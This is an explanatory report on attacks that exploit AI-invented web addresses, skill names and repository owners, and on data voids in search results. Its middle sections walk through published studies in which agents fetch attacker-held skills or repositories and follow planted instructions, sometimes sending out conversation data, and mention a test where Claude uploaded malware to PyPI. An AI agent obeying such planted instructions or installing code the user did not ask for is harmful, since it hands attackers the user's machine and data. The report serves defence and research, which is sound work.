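A brand can also register the names itself. Large companies already do this with some lookalikes. *Sound-skwatter* (2023), a study of domains that sound like well-known ones, found that Microsoft, Meta, Netflix and TripAdvisor held several confusing names. The Conversation's researchers put the price of a domain at about 10 Australian dollars, so all 250,000 would cost about A$2.5 million. That averages about A$2,740 for each of the 913 brands, or about 274 domains each.

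Registering the invented domains is cheap for a bank, but it covers only the names that two small models produced in one survey. Netcraft considers defensive registration impractical because models will always invent more names. A brand would also have to keep renewing the domains, since a model may keep suggesting a name after its registration lapses. It seems worthwhile to register only the few names that several models repeat at low temperatures.

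### Checking who owns an address

Chatbots could check that an address exists before showing it, but as with packages, this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, and the share of links it confirmed as dead fell below 1 per cent in each model's answers. The tool confirms that a link is dead only when a server replies that the page doesn't exist. An unregistered domain has no server to reply, so the tool labels the link "unknown".

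Asking a model to check the URLs in its code isn't enough to keep malicious ones out. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and told it to check every URL it wrote. They tested it on requests chosen because they had previously produced malicious URLs, and the rate of malicious code fell only from 50 to 29 per cent. They recommend checking each URL against security databases before the user sees it. This would catch known scam addresses but would miss a phantom domain on the first day an attacker used it.

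A better test is whether the domain belongs to the organisation the user asked about. Unit 42's system compares a domain's registration date, registrant and name servers with those of the brand's real sites. For common requests, such as a bank's login page, a chatbot could use a list of official domains. Nabil Benamar, a computer scientist at Moulay Ismail University, recommends such lists in CircleID's *Phantom Squatting*. He also recommends preventing agents from automatically opening a model-generated address until something else has confirmed it.

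Ownership checks can also fail. Many registrants hide their names, and companies often use outside providers whose domains don't match their own. The fake Wells Fargo page was on a domain that belongs to Google, so a check has to confirm that the owner is Wells Fargo, not just that it is reputable. For a small company or an obscure programming service, there may be no list of official domains.

Unit 42 calls the problem "inherently unpatchable" because models will always invent plausible names. That may be true of a model on its own, but a chatbot doesn't have to display every address its model writes. Rao and colleagues suggest allowing only links to pages that the system has visited. If the system takes those pages from search results and never opens an address the model has guessed, an attacker could no longer reach users just by registering a phantom domain. The attacker would have to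 get the fake site into the search results, as the people who cloned Russell & Bromley's shop did.

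## Agents that install skills and repositories that do not exist

When a chatbot invents a web address, the user still has to click on it, but an agent can make up a name, fetch whatever is there and follow the instructions it finds, all in response to one request. In one study from July 2026, models often recommended skills that didn't exist. In another from the same month, coding assistants downloaded a popular project from the wrong account and ran the researchers' test code. No public case appears to show a criminal exploiting an invented name this way against a real user, although several incidents in 2026 came close.

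### From a request to a running command

A skill is typically a folder with a text file of instructions for a task, as *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains. The folder can also hold scripts and reference material. When the agent uses the skill, it loads the instructions into the same context as the user's request. An agent that can run commands may then carry out instructions written in plain English, so a malicious skill needs no program code.

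Suppose a user asks an agent to find and install a skill that sorts invoices. The model makes up a name, and an attacker has already published a skill under that name. Something could still stop the attack at each step:

| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The model makes up a name | The agent looks for the exact name in a trusted catalogue |
| The agent requests the skill from a registry | The registry has reserved or blocked the name |
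| The registry sends the attacker's files | A scanner or the agent inspects the files and their publisher |
| The agent installs the skill | The user refuses permission |
| The agent follows the instructions | The agent needs permission for each command, or has no access to anything valuable |

A programmer often reads a model's answer before installing a package it recommends, but a single agent can invent a skill's name, recommend it, install the skill and later follow its instructions. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skills That Don't Exist* that many agents install skills without asking. Those that do ask often show only the name, and an invented name looks as sensible as a real one.

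To confirm that the steps work in sequence, the team published a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had repeatedly invented. When the researchers repeated the original request, Claude Code recommended the name again. They told it to install the skill, and it found and installed their copy. The test took place in an isolated environment, and Claude Code did not install the skill unprompted.

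### How often models invented skill names

Yuan and colleagues sent 15,000 requests to 12 configurations (four models queried directly and eight agents). Of these requests, 10,000 described a popular published skill and asked for its name, so a correct answer existed. The other 5,000 came from developers' questions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. The team counted a name as invented only if it appeared neither in the skill catalogues nor on GitHub.

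Every configuration invented names. The rate ranged from 6.5 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, queried directly, to 62.0 per cent for the agent OpenCode running Ministral-3 8B, a small open model. The average was 29.4 per cent on the requests based on published skills and 43.1 per cent on the developers' questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36.7 per cent, even though it was the only model whose training data extended past the launch of the skills standard in December 2025. It was also the only one that could not search the web.

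These rates count each name once, however often a model gave it, as in Netcraft's first survey of login addresses. They also leave out requests for which the model named no skill, which can hide large differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 49.4 per cent when the team queried it directly and 34.6 per cent inside Claude Code, but it invented 2,982 names in the first setting and only 81 in the second. Claude Code named no skill for 90.9 per cent of requests.

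The figure of 43.1 per cent probably overstates the danger in ordinary conversation. The team took forum questions about tools and plugins as well as skills, and many of them had no matching skill. But the instructions required the model to recommend skills and to write every name in lower case with hyphens. A model that recommended a well-known ad blocker in that format was counted as inventing a skill, even though the advice was reasonable. This was still an error, because the instructions also required the model to name nothing it could not verify, and it would be dangerous if an agent then tried to install a skill of that name.

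### Why searching and self-checking failed

The team required every model except Claude Opus 4.7 to search the web before recommending a skill. Even so, about half of the names that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-4.5-Air gave when queried directly were made up. Many of these were ordinary phrases for a task, such as editing text, or the names of familiar programs. A web search for such a name returns plenty of relevant pages even if no one has published a skill under that exact name. Only a search of the skill catalogues could show whether the skill exists. This could explain why models that searched still made up names, but the team didn't compare the same model with and without search, so the study can't show how much searching helped.

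Asking the models to check names didn't work either. Yuan and colleagues showed seven models a mixture of real and invented skill names and asked whether each skill existed. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of name equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of real names accepted}+\text{share of invented names rejected}}{2}$$

When the models judged names from their own earlier answers, they rejected 91 per cent of the invented ones but accepted only 10 per cent of the real ones. The average of the two is about 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a model that always answered "no".

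The models scored only 53 per cent when checking names from other models. The simpler explanation is that they lacked information about what the catalogues contained, so they rejected nearly every name. Yuan and colleagues argue instead that a model checks a name with the same tendencies that produced it, but shared tendencies can't be the main problem, because the models did badly on names they hadn't produced.

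Filters for near-misspellings would catch few of the names, since only 9.3 per cent were a small edit away from the name of a real skill. The true share may be higher, because the team compared the names with only 22,805 real skills, while SkillsMP, the largest catalogue in the study, lists more than 1.7 million.

### How few names would cover most errors

The researchers tested how often invented skill names recur by sending 500 of the requests to seven configurations, ten times each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented names for a request, the most common one appeared in 7.8 of the ten runs on average. For the open models, the average was only 1.5 to 2 runs.

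The 25 most frequent names accounted for 63 per cent of Claude Sonnet's invented recommendations, and 50 names accounted for 96 per cent. Across all seven configurations combined, 500 names accounted for 57 per cent.

These figures are weaker evidence about real attacks than they seem, because the researchers took the names from the same answers they used to measure coverage. With only 500 requests, each repeated ten times, a short list of names will naturally cover many of the errors. An attacker would have to guess what strangers will ask. A better test would collect names from one set of questions and measure how often they appear in answers to another.

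It is also unclear how many invented names the models share. The study reports 5,669 different invented names, of which 410 came from more than one configuration. Those 410 reportedly made up 15.3 per cent of 6,212 invented recommendations. That leaves almost exactly one recommendation for each of the other names, so the total seems to count a name once per configuration, however often a model gave it. But the separate results for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338 invented names, about three times the 6,212. The two totals can't both describe the same data, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

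### What retrieval gained and what it cost

Yuan and colleagues tested defences on four open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 of the requests. For retrieval, they built an index of real skills, gave the model the ten names that best matched each request, and told it to recommend only from that list. For self-refinement, they gave the model its own answer back and told it to remove any name it couldn't verify.

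| Defence | Invented share of names | Requests for which the model named no skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 73.9% |
| Retrieval | 3.2% | 68.0% |
| Self-refinement | 33.2% | 87.4% |
| Both | 2.7% | 79.4% |

Self-refinement mostly made the models stop answering. Retrieval worked far better, but when a correct skill existed, even the best model with retrieval named it only 16 per cent of the time.

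Retrieval raised the average share of correct answers across the four models from about 10 to about 14 per cent, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it "crippled the agent's usefulness". The agents were already poor at this task without the defence. With retrieval, the share of correct answers rose from 1.7 to 12.9 per cent and from 2.2 to 15.4 per cent for the two weaker models, but fell from 16.5 to 10.0 per cent and from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent for the two stronger ones. The models also named a skill slightly more often than before.

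The defence made the stronger models invent fewer names, but they also gave fewer correct answers. The best of them lost about five correct answers per hundred requests, while the invented share of its names fell from 22.8 to 0.6 per cent. This seems worthwhile, because a missing recommendation wastes some of the user's time, while an invented one could give an attacker control of the computer. But people may stop using an agent that finds the right skill so rarely, and the defence won't protect them if they switch to one that guesses freely.

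The trade-off may also be less severe than these tests suggest. The models saw only the ten names, without the descriptions that would have helped them choose. The team also accepted only the exact skill it had written the request from, although another of the 1.7 million might have done the job equally well. But retrieval only makes the model choose a skill that exists, so recommending an attacker's skill counts as a success if that skill is in the index.

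The team also tried accepting a name only if two models gave it independently. This filter removed 92.8 per cent of the invented names but also more than half of the real ones. The invented names that got through were the ones several models shared, which are the most useful to an attacker.

### The wrong owner for a new repository

A repository is an online folder that holds a project's code. Its address on GitHub includes both the owner's name and the project's name, but people tend to remember only the project's. If a user asks a coding assistant to download a project by name, the model has to supply the owner's name.

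Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to download each of 15 popular repositories, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong address 92.4 per cent of the time for the ten repositories created in 2025, compared with 0.9 per cent for the five created between 2013 and 2018. The models seem to have learned the owners of the older projects in training. Newer models will know more of the 2025 projects, but they will have the same problem with projects that become popular after their training ends.

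The paper's maximum rate for repositories is 85 per cent in the abstract and 100 per cent in the introduction. The detailed results support the higher figure, because in 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, the model never gave the right owner. The 85 per cent may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

Many of the wrong answers named an existing GitHub account as the owner, and an attacker can't register a name that is already taken. Only 27 per cent of the answers about recent repositories contained an owner name that was free. But many of the free names followed a simple pattern, so an attacker could predict them without asking a model.

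In tests of Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a text window, 93.4 per cent of addresses were correct when the assistant had searched the web first and 0.9 per cent when it hadn't. A search for a project usually leads to a page that states its address, whereas a search for a made-up skill name leads to pages about the general task. The assistant decided when to search, so the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

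Small changes in the wording of a request affected whether the assistant searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when the researchers told it to download one of the projects, but always did when they asked what the project's address was. Gemini 3 Flash searched in both cases, but rarely did when they asked it to write out the command. Users can't be expected to know this, and an assistant's developer can change how it behaves. With Gemini 3 Flash, a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI went wrong in at least 65 per cent of runs. In the April version, the error rate was 5.6 per cent for a direct instruction but remained at 90 per cent when the researchers asked for a written command.

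### Testing the whole attack

In the full test of coding assistants, Spira and colleagues registered an owner name that models often gave for one trending project and put a harmless copy of the project there. They then added test instructions or a test script to the downloaded files on their own machine. They ran each combination of assistant, model and test 20 times.

They also tested three general assistants, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, which can install skills from ClawHub. Here the user named a real skill, but the assistant got its identifier wrong, for instance by dropping a word. These tests had ten runs each. The table covers the tests in which the researchers tried to get the assistant to run their code:

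| Assistant | Model | Fetched the wrong copy | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 40% |
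| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 each | 100% each |

In other tests, the attack was meant to make the assistant misuse its own tools, for example by sending out a summary of the conversation. With these tests included, attack success rates still ranged from 20 to 65 per cent for coding assistants and from 40 to 100 per cent for general ones.

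The samples are too small for a ranking. Four successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent, and ten out of ten with a rate as low as 69 per cent. The researchers also tested all the coding assistants on the same project, which they chose because models so often got its owner wrong.

The high rates for general assistants also depend on the choice of skills. In a separate test of 14 skills on OpenClaw, 127 of 140 attempts led to an unregistered identifier. But the researchers had picked skills whose names were likely to cause this, so the result doesn't apply to all of the more than 56,000 skills on ClawHub. The result is still worrying because one of the 14 was ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, and OpenClaw never installed the right one in 40 attempts with four models.

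The team tested the malicious skill separately by installing it privately on its own machine, so the skill never had to pass ClawHub's security scans. The 100 per cent success rate therefore covers only the attack on the assistant. A real attacker would also have to get past the scans.

Once they had the files, some coding assistants read the project's introduction and ran the script in response to the original request, while others waited until the user asked, for example, how to run the project. None refused because of what the files contained, even when the hidden instructions were crude. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex did best among the general assistants. It was the only one that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it ran the test code in only four of ten trials.

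### The companies' replies

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies involved, most of which replied that the problem fell outside their security programmes. GitHub considers it normal for people to create repositories under names that nobody is using. Cursor's programme excludes attacks in which an assistant follows untrusted instructions, and OpenAI's excludes most problems with what models write. Anthropic and xAI referred the researchers to separate contacts for model behaviour. Google opened a bug report without promising a fix, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards.

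Most of these replies are reasonable on their own. GitHub didn't choose the wrong owner, and the company that trained the model doesn't control the assistant that fetched the files. But together they leave the user with no one who accepts responsibility for the mistake.

OpenClaw replied that users who install a skill are trusting it, and that this trust covers harm the skill causes. This reply is harder to defend because, in these tests, the user asked for one skill and the assistant installed another.

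ClawHub gave the most useful reply. It agreed that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk but said its scans should block malicious releases. It was considering reserving risky names, checking new names that closely resemble existing ones, and making assistants confirm a skill's details before installing it. Spira and colleagues doubt that the scans are enough, since other researchers have evaded them with simple methods and found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

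### How close real attacks have come

Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt that describes the site for AI agents. The best evidence from real companies comes from a test in August 2026. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered.

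The researchers registered a few of these names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when installed. Within an hour, they received a report from a computer at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Agents therefore do install packages from unknown publishers inside real companies, but they took these names from company documents rather than inventing them. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, who blames agents that treat such documents "as ground truth".

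During the same research, Hertz found that someone had already published malware under one such name. 三村 (2026) reports in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* that the agent documentation of Clerk, a login service, could lead an agent to an npm package that Clerk didn't own. During installation, the package sent information about the computer to an outside server. Clerk has since corrected the package name in its documentation.

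Sophos describes a security test in which the AI model Claude carried out such an attack itself. Claude found an unregistered name in a document and uploaded malware to PyPI under that name, and 15 real systems downloaded it.

Attackers have also spread malicious skills on a large scale by imitating real names. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who created GitHub accounts resembling those of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The copied Paperclip skills appeared on skills.sh, a skill catalogue, on 5 July 2026. They were harmless until 11 July, when the attacker added instructions that made agents download a program that steals passwords and access keys.

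By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations of these skills. That total combines several related skills, and one user can account for many installations, so it isn't a count of victims. The hosting companies removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. The skills had stayed online for three weeks after they turned malicious, whereas someone had spotted each of the same attacker's two malicious PyPI packages within two hours of its release.

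These cases cover most of the steps separately. Agents install things under names that nobody has checked, and attackers publish malicious skills and register names that agents will look up. In none of them did an agent install, for a real user, a skill or repository whose name a model had invented and an attacker already held. Such a case would be hard to recognise afterwards unless the agent had recorded where the name came from.

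### Checks before an agent installs anything

Yuan and colleagues recommend that an agent look up the exact name in an authenticated index and refuse any name that doesn't lead to a specific skill. As with packages and domains, the lookup no longer helps once an attacker has registered the name, so the agent also has to check that the publisher is the one the user meant.

Spira and colleagues propose that assistants always search before they download anything. Their results show that this would help greatly with repositories but wouldn't be enough. For one project, models that searched still chose the wrong address in roughly half the runs, because another project had a similar name. Search also failed for three ClawHub skills with Chinese documentation, leaving English speakers with a data void that an attacker could fill. When someone searched for these skills by their English titles, the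 top ten results didn't include the real skill, and the researchers' own English-language copy came first.

A verified publisher is a better sign that a skill is safe than popularity is. The attacker in the Paperclip case reached the trending list within a week, so an agent that preferred popular skills might well have chosen a malicious one. ClawHub accepts publishers whose accounts are only a week old, and SkillsMP collects skills automatically from public repositories. A company could limit its agents to publishers it has approved, but that would also exclude useful skills by unknown developers.

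Reserving names would work better for repositories than for skills. GitHub could predict many of the wrong owner names for a trending project and reserve them, or redirect them to the real project. Invented skill names are more varied, so a reserved list would miss many of them. Spira and colleagues also suggest preventing different owners from using the same repository name. This would be very disruptive on GitHub, where developers routinely work on their own copies of a project under its original name.

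Asking the user for approval helps only if the request includes something that distinguishes the real skill from the attacker's. The publisher, the age of the account and the source of the name might do this, but the name alone doesn't. Approval should also apply to a particular version, because anyone who inspected the Paperclip skills before 11 July would have found nothing wrong with them. The assistant also has to ask, but Cline's default settings let it run Python scripts without asking.

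If all of this fails, isolation can limit the damage. NanoClaw told the researchers that the malicious code had stayed inside its container, a sealed-off part of the computer, as intended. But the code could still send out anything the agent could access there, including the conversation. ZeroClaw blocked the command that the test skill used to send data out, but the data left through the user's web browser instead. An agent that installs unfamiliar skills therefore needs limits on every route to the internet, and it shouldn't hold passwords or access keys that its task doesn't require.

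## Detecting data voids and filling them first

Coding assistants would have had a better chance of finding the right ClawHub skills if the developers of the three documented in Chinese had also published English pages. Since 2018, researchers who study data voids have recommended finding such gaps and filling them with good material before an attacker does. They have tested several tools for this, including warnings, a way to measure progress and software for journalists. Most tests involved search engines or social media, so it is less clear how much these tools would help with AI answers.

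### Why data voids need constant management

Deleting bad pages doesn't close a data void. Golebiewski and boyd pointed out in 2018 that new bad pages can easily replace the deleted ones if nobody has written good ones. They want search companies and writers to work together to find and fill risky voids. In her essay for Data & Society, boyd recalls that she and Golebiewski taught product teams at technology companies about the problem. They also brought together comedians, content creators and campaigners to make material for particular voids.

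How well this works depends on the type of void. Breaking news and strategic new terms take search companies by surprise, although good coverage of a news event eventually outweighs the false material, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's summary of the 2019 report. Outdated terms and problematic queries are easier to handle, presumably because their wording stays the same for years, so engineers have time to notice bad results and writers have time to produce better pages. With fragmented concepts, a company has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing, and Golebiewski and boyd observe that this decision is itself political when the subject is politically charged.

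Golebiewski and boyd conclude that nobody can eliminate data voids, and therefore treat them as a security vulnerability that needs continual attention. Events keep making obscure places famous and people keep coining phrases, so writers can't cover every term in advance. Manipulators also have more to gain from writing about an obscure term than the people who would correct them. Search companies could refuse to answer some queries, but this would raise human rights concerns. In a passage that Nieman Lab quotes, Golebiewski and boyd expect the problem to be worse in languages other than English, which have less material online.

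### Google's warning banners

A search company that can't fill a data void can still warn people about it, as Google did with three kinds of banner it introduced between 2020 and 2022. Search Engine Land's *Google Search notice warns searchers when results are new and possibly unreliable* reports that the banner for quickly changing results told people that reliable sources can take time to cover a new topic.

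The 1.4 million queries that Robertson and colleagues collected came from links that people had posted on social media between 2006 and 2023. Each link opened a page of search results. Every query was therefore one that somebody had publicly invited others to look up, much as an attacker does when priming an audience. The team ran all the queries on Google three times:

| Banner | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
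|---|---|---|---|
| Low relevance | 14,121 | 13,406 | 18,593 |
| Low quality | 301 | 221 | 0 |
| Changing quickly | 2 | 2 | 10 |

About 1 per cent of the queries produced a banner, but only one in 4,800 produced the low-quality banner in the first round. That banner was most likely to appear when the results came from sites with poor reliability ratings, and was more common for queries with conspiracy-related words.

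The banner was also erratic. In June 2024 the team repeated the 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. The banner never appeared for 166 of them, always appeared for 40 and sometimes appeared for 90. The other five returned no results. In *The Quiet Disappearance of Google’s Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*, co-author Williams (2025) shows two results pages for "vril lizard", a mythical creature that supposedly controls politicians' minds. Google produced the pages within hours of each other, and only one has the banner.

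Changes in the search results explain some of why the banner came and went. For 25 of the 90 unstable queries, one page was in the results every time the banner appeared and never when it didn't. Combinations of up to three pages could account for 67 of the queries. But with up to 100 results collected per search, there are so many possible combinations that some may fit by chance.

About 1.5 per cent of the queries used an advanced search command, such as one that restricts results to a single website. None of them produced the low-quality banner, even though some led only to Infowars or to Natural News, a health site with a reliability score of zero. At the average rate, four or five of these queries would have produced the banner in October 2023, so its absence is unlikely to be luck, though the numbers are small.

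Robertson and colleagues suggest that Google wanted to avoid accusing a particular site. The banner said only that some results might be unreliable, but if they all came from one site, readers would know which site was meant. Google has also said that it respects the choices of users who look for low-quality content. That is reasonable when people write their own queries. But someone who clicks a link on social media may not realise that the results are restricted to one site, and Google, unlike DuckDuckGo, didn't tell them.

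The low-quality banner disappeared in August 2024 without an announcement, and better results don't seem to be the reason. For queries that had produced the banner in both earlier rounds, the average reliability score of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.627 in March and 0.619 in September.

### How many voids the banners missed

The team also trained a small neural network to predict the low-quality banner, using the 301 queries that had produced it and 903 that hadn't. The network links queries to the websites in their results, so a query tends to get a high score if its results resemble those of queries with a banner. When the team applied the network to all the queries, it flagged 58 times as many results pages as Google had in October 2023 and 29 times as many in March 2024.

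These multiples are uncertain. Two people checked the network's 20 most confident predictions, but that is little evidence about the thousands of others. Only 15 of the 74 queries that first produced a banner in March were among the network's 1,000 most confident predictions. Google's inconsistency must explain some of that poor match.

A simpler test gives a similar total. Between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent of the results pages had an average reliability score of 0.5 or less. But only 18 per cent of the pages that Google had labelled in October 2023 scored that low, so the test and the banner mostly identified different pages. The study is good evidence that Google left many poor results pages unlabelled, but weak evidence of how many.

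### Measuring progress in a void

Someone who tries to fill a void needs to know whether the effort is working. Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, in *Data Void Exploits*, first presented in 2024, propose a simple measure. Most of the team worked at New York University Abu Dhabi, where Guerra and colleagues later planted their false pages. They sort the search results for a term into those that spread the false story, those that counter it and those that are irrelevant. Each side's score is then

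$$E=\sum_i \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of that side's $i$-th page. First place is worth 1 and tenth place 0.1, so first place counts as much as second, third and sixth together. This suits a results page, because people rarely look far down it.

The team tested the measure on Nellie Ohr, whose name appeared in a conspiracy theory in mid-2017. The theory's supporters used her name to discredit the investigation into Donald Trump's alleged links with Russia. The researchers searched Google with a series of cut-off dates to reconstruct what people would have seen each month, and used ChatGPT-3.5 to classify the pages. Pages attacking the investigation filled the void first. Pages debunking the theory scored highest when mainstream newspapers joined in, which was also when searches peaked. Each side then gained ground in turn, and the results stabilized after about two years. The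 reconstruction is approximate because such a search can't show pages that have since gone offline.

### The disinformer and the mitigator

Mannino and colleagues also describe the contest over a void as a game between a disinformer and a mitigator, each with a fixed pool of pages. In every round, the players move at the same time, and each publishes one page or skips the turn. The search engine then ranks everything again, and the player with the higher score is winning. Players are also limited by the cost of each page, which is proportional to the influence of its site, so an article in a national newspaper costs more than a blog post.

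The researchers compared three strategies. A random player picks any page. A greedy player starts with the page likely to rank highest, judged by its relevance to the search and the influence of its site. A multiobjective player also subtracts the cost. Because cost is proportional to influence, this gives influence less weight and relevance more.

Suppose the mitigator has three pages left, with these invented values:

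| Page | Expected ranking strength | Cost | Strength minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Regional newspaper | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Personal blog | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The disinformer's pages rank first and third, an irrelevant page ranks second, and an earlier page by the mitigator ranks fourth. The disinformer scores $1+\tfrac13=1.33$ and the mitigator scores $0.25$.

A greedy mitigator publishes the national newspaper's article at a cost of 10, and it ranks first. The disinformer's new page ranks fifth, and the older pages move down. The mitigator now leads with first and sixth place, for a score of $1+\tfrac16=1.17$. The disinformer holds second, fourth and fifth, for $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac15=0.95$.

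A multiobjective mitigator instead publishes the regional newspaper's article, which reaches second place. The mitigator has spent only 4 and raised its score to $\tfrac12+\tfrac16=0.67$, but the disinformer keeps first place and has $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac15=1.45$.

The researchers simulated the game with Wikipedia pages on four pairs of opposing ideas, such as optimism and pessimism. An aggressive strategy beat the random one 95 per cent of the time. The multiobjective strategy was cheaper than the greedy one in the early rounds, and the researchers recommend it to mitigators with little money. The mitigator's best choice was the same whatever strategy the disinformer used.

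However, a mitigator that chooses the best order can beat a random strategy and still lose every round if its pool is weak. The order matters mainly at the start, because players who use up their pools publish the same pages at the same total cost, whatever order they chose. In the simulation, both sides start with an empty void, whereas the people who spread the "crisis actor" story had years to prepare. The Wikipedia pages contained no disinformation, so the game tests how pages rank and can't show what readers would believe.

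The team advises mitigators to form alliances, link to one another's pages and get influential sites to publish their material. Both planting experiments support this, since the site that hosted a page made a large difference. Wikipedia is an obvious candidate. Tripodi and Moeller, in *Data Voids and Echo Chambers*, describe how a gap in Wikipedia can lead to a data void that companies or political groups exploit. But a page that anyone can edit needs protection. EC and colleagues recount that after the Parkland shooting, people tried so often to insert conspiracy theories into the "Crisis actor" article that Wikipedia restricted who could edit it.

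### A tool for journalists

Mannino and colleagues assume that the mitigator already knows which term to contest. Flores Saviaga, Feng and Savage (2022), in *Datavoidant*, describe software for finding such topics. They designed it for independent journalists who serve communities that large newsrooms often neglect, such as Latino, Black and Native American people in the United States. Before the 2020 election, false claims in Spanish about postal voting circulated on Facebook while large newsrooms focused on the issues they assumed mattered to Latino voters.

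In interviews, journalists said that they looked for voids together and checked Facebook every day, but that the process usually took days because they did so much of it by hand. Datavoidant sorts Facebook posts by topic and uses charts and automatic summaries to show where material is lacking. It also has a private area where journalists can share findings and decide who will cover what.

Twenty-two independent journalists then tried the system. They said it helped them see what was happening more quickly and easily, and that they felt more confident about the material they created. This suggests journalists would find the tool useful, but it doesn't show whether their stories would reach people before the false claims did. The system also relies on collecting posts from Facebook, so it would miss a void that existed only in web search.

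### Finding voids without helping attackers

Data voids are hard to detect, as Golebiewski and boyd note, and an attacker may already have filled the gap by the time many people search for a term. Search companies can see a sudden rise in queries first, but outsiders have to look for other signs, such as the links that Robertson and colleagues collected, which show what people are telling others to search for. The method also picks up terms in common use, since 1,972 of the queries their network flagged were also in a Microsoft list of queries that many people had entered in Bing around January 2020.

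Publishing a list of voids could help attackers, just as a list of invented package names could. EC and colleagues studied only well-known voids, to avoid drawing attention to new ones. Attackers don't need a list of unused words, because they can make up a name like Ulvexa. But a list of questions that many people ask and no good page answers would help them, because they could skip the priming. Researchers could share that kind of list privately with search companies and publishers.

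### When counter-content spreads the term

Even a good article can introduce people to a false story, as the Cooper interview may have done. Golebiewski and boyd concluded that videos debunking the "crisis actor" theory also helped spread it. But EC and colleagues point out that such coverage may protect people by warning them in advance.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose $N$ people would search for a term anyway, and that a good article would reduce the share who are misled from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The article also leads $M$ more people to search for the term. It does more good than harm if

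$$N(p_0-p_1)>M\,p_1$$

If 1,000 people would search anyway and the article cuts the share who are misled from 30 to 5 per cent, it protects 250 people. It would have to attract 5,000 new searchers to mislead as many. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real void. But $p_1$, the share still misled after the article is published, is unlikely to be zero, because people may believe a conspiracy theory even when accurate information is readily available, as EC and colleagues point out.

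EC and colleagues suggest that a data void may do the most harm before its search term becomes famous, while the few people who look it up find only the false story and form a community around it. Golebiewski and boyd, by contrast, think a void is generally not a liability until searches rise. If EC and colleagues are right, waiting for a surge in searches is a mistake, because the people misled over several years also count towards $N$.

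Mitigators can avoid much of this conflict by answering a question without advertising it. A plain page that explains the origin of a rumour will reach people who search for the rumour without introducing it to a television audience. The page still has to be easy to find. In the planting experiment, none of the low-visibility pages appeared in an answer, and an accurate page on a similar site would probably have done no better. A hospital or a library could publish such a page on its existing site without issuing a press release.

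### The cost to new, local and minority subjects

A search company could also demote or hide any claim that only one or two pages support. This would stop many data-void exploits, but it would also hide honest material. Harrold-Oklaunion, the Texas community of 500 people, will never have many independent sources. The same is true of a rare disease in its first year or a festival that only a village newspaper covers. If one in a hundred such subjects involved a planted page, refusing to answer questions about them would withhold 99 honest answers for each false one it stopped.

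Reliability ratings don't solve this problem, because they are scarcest for these subjects. Robertson and colleagues used ratings that covered 11,519 sites, but for more than a third of the queries, the October 2023 results included no rated sites, leaving aside social media. Treating unrated sites as suspect would also penalise the small independent outlets that Datavoidant was meant to help, making some voids harder to fill.

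A warning does less damage than a refusal, but Robertson and colleagues cite research suggesting that warnings about sources of unknown reputation may slightly reduce people's trust in accurate sources. Guerra and colleagues think it may take human judgement to tell planted disinformation from a niche, minority or emerging view. They suggest that AI answers should flag thinly supported claims without dismissing them. For example, an answer could state that all its information about a festival comes from one local newspaper. That would be true and useful to a visitor, and a similar sentence about Ulvexa would give a parent a reason to doubt the answer.

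### What carries over to AI answers

An AI system that searches the web retrieves a page of results, though the person reading its answer may never see it. A detector like the one Robertson and colleagues built could examine the retrieved pages before the model uses them. It would need little computing power because it has only about a million parameters, far fewer than a language model. But the researchers left out websites that appeared only once in their data, so the detector could miss a site that an attacker had just set up for one void. A false page on a respected site could also make the results look better to the detector.

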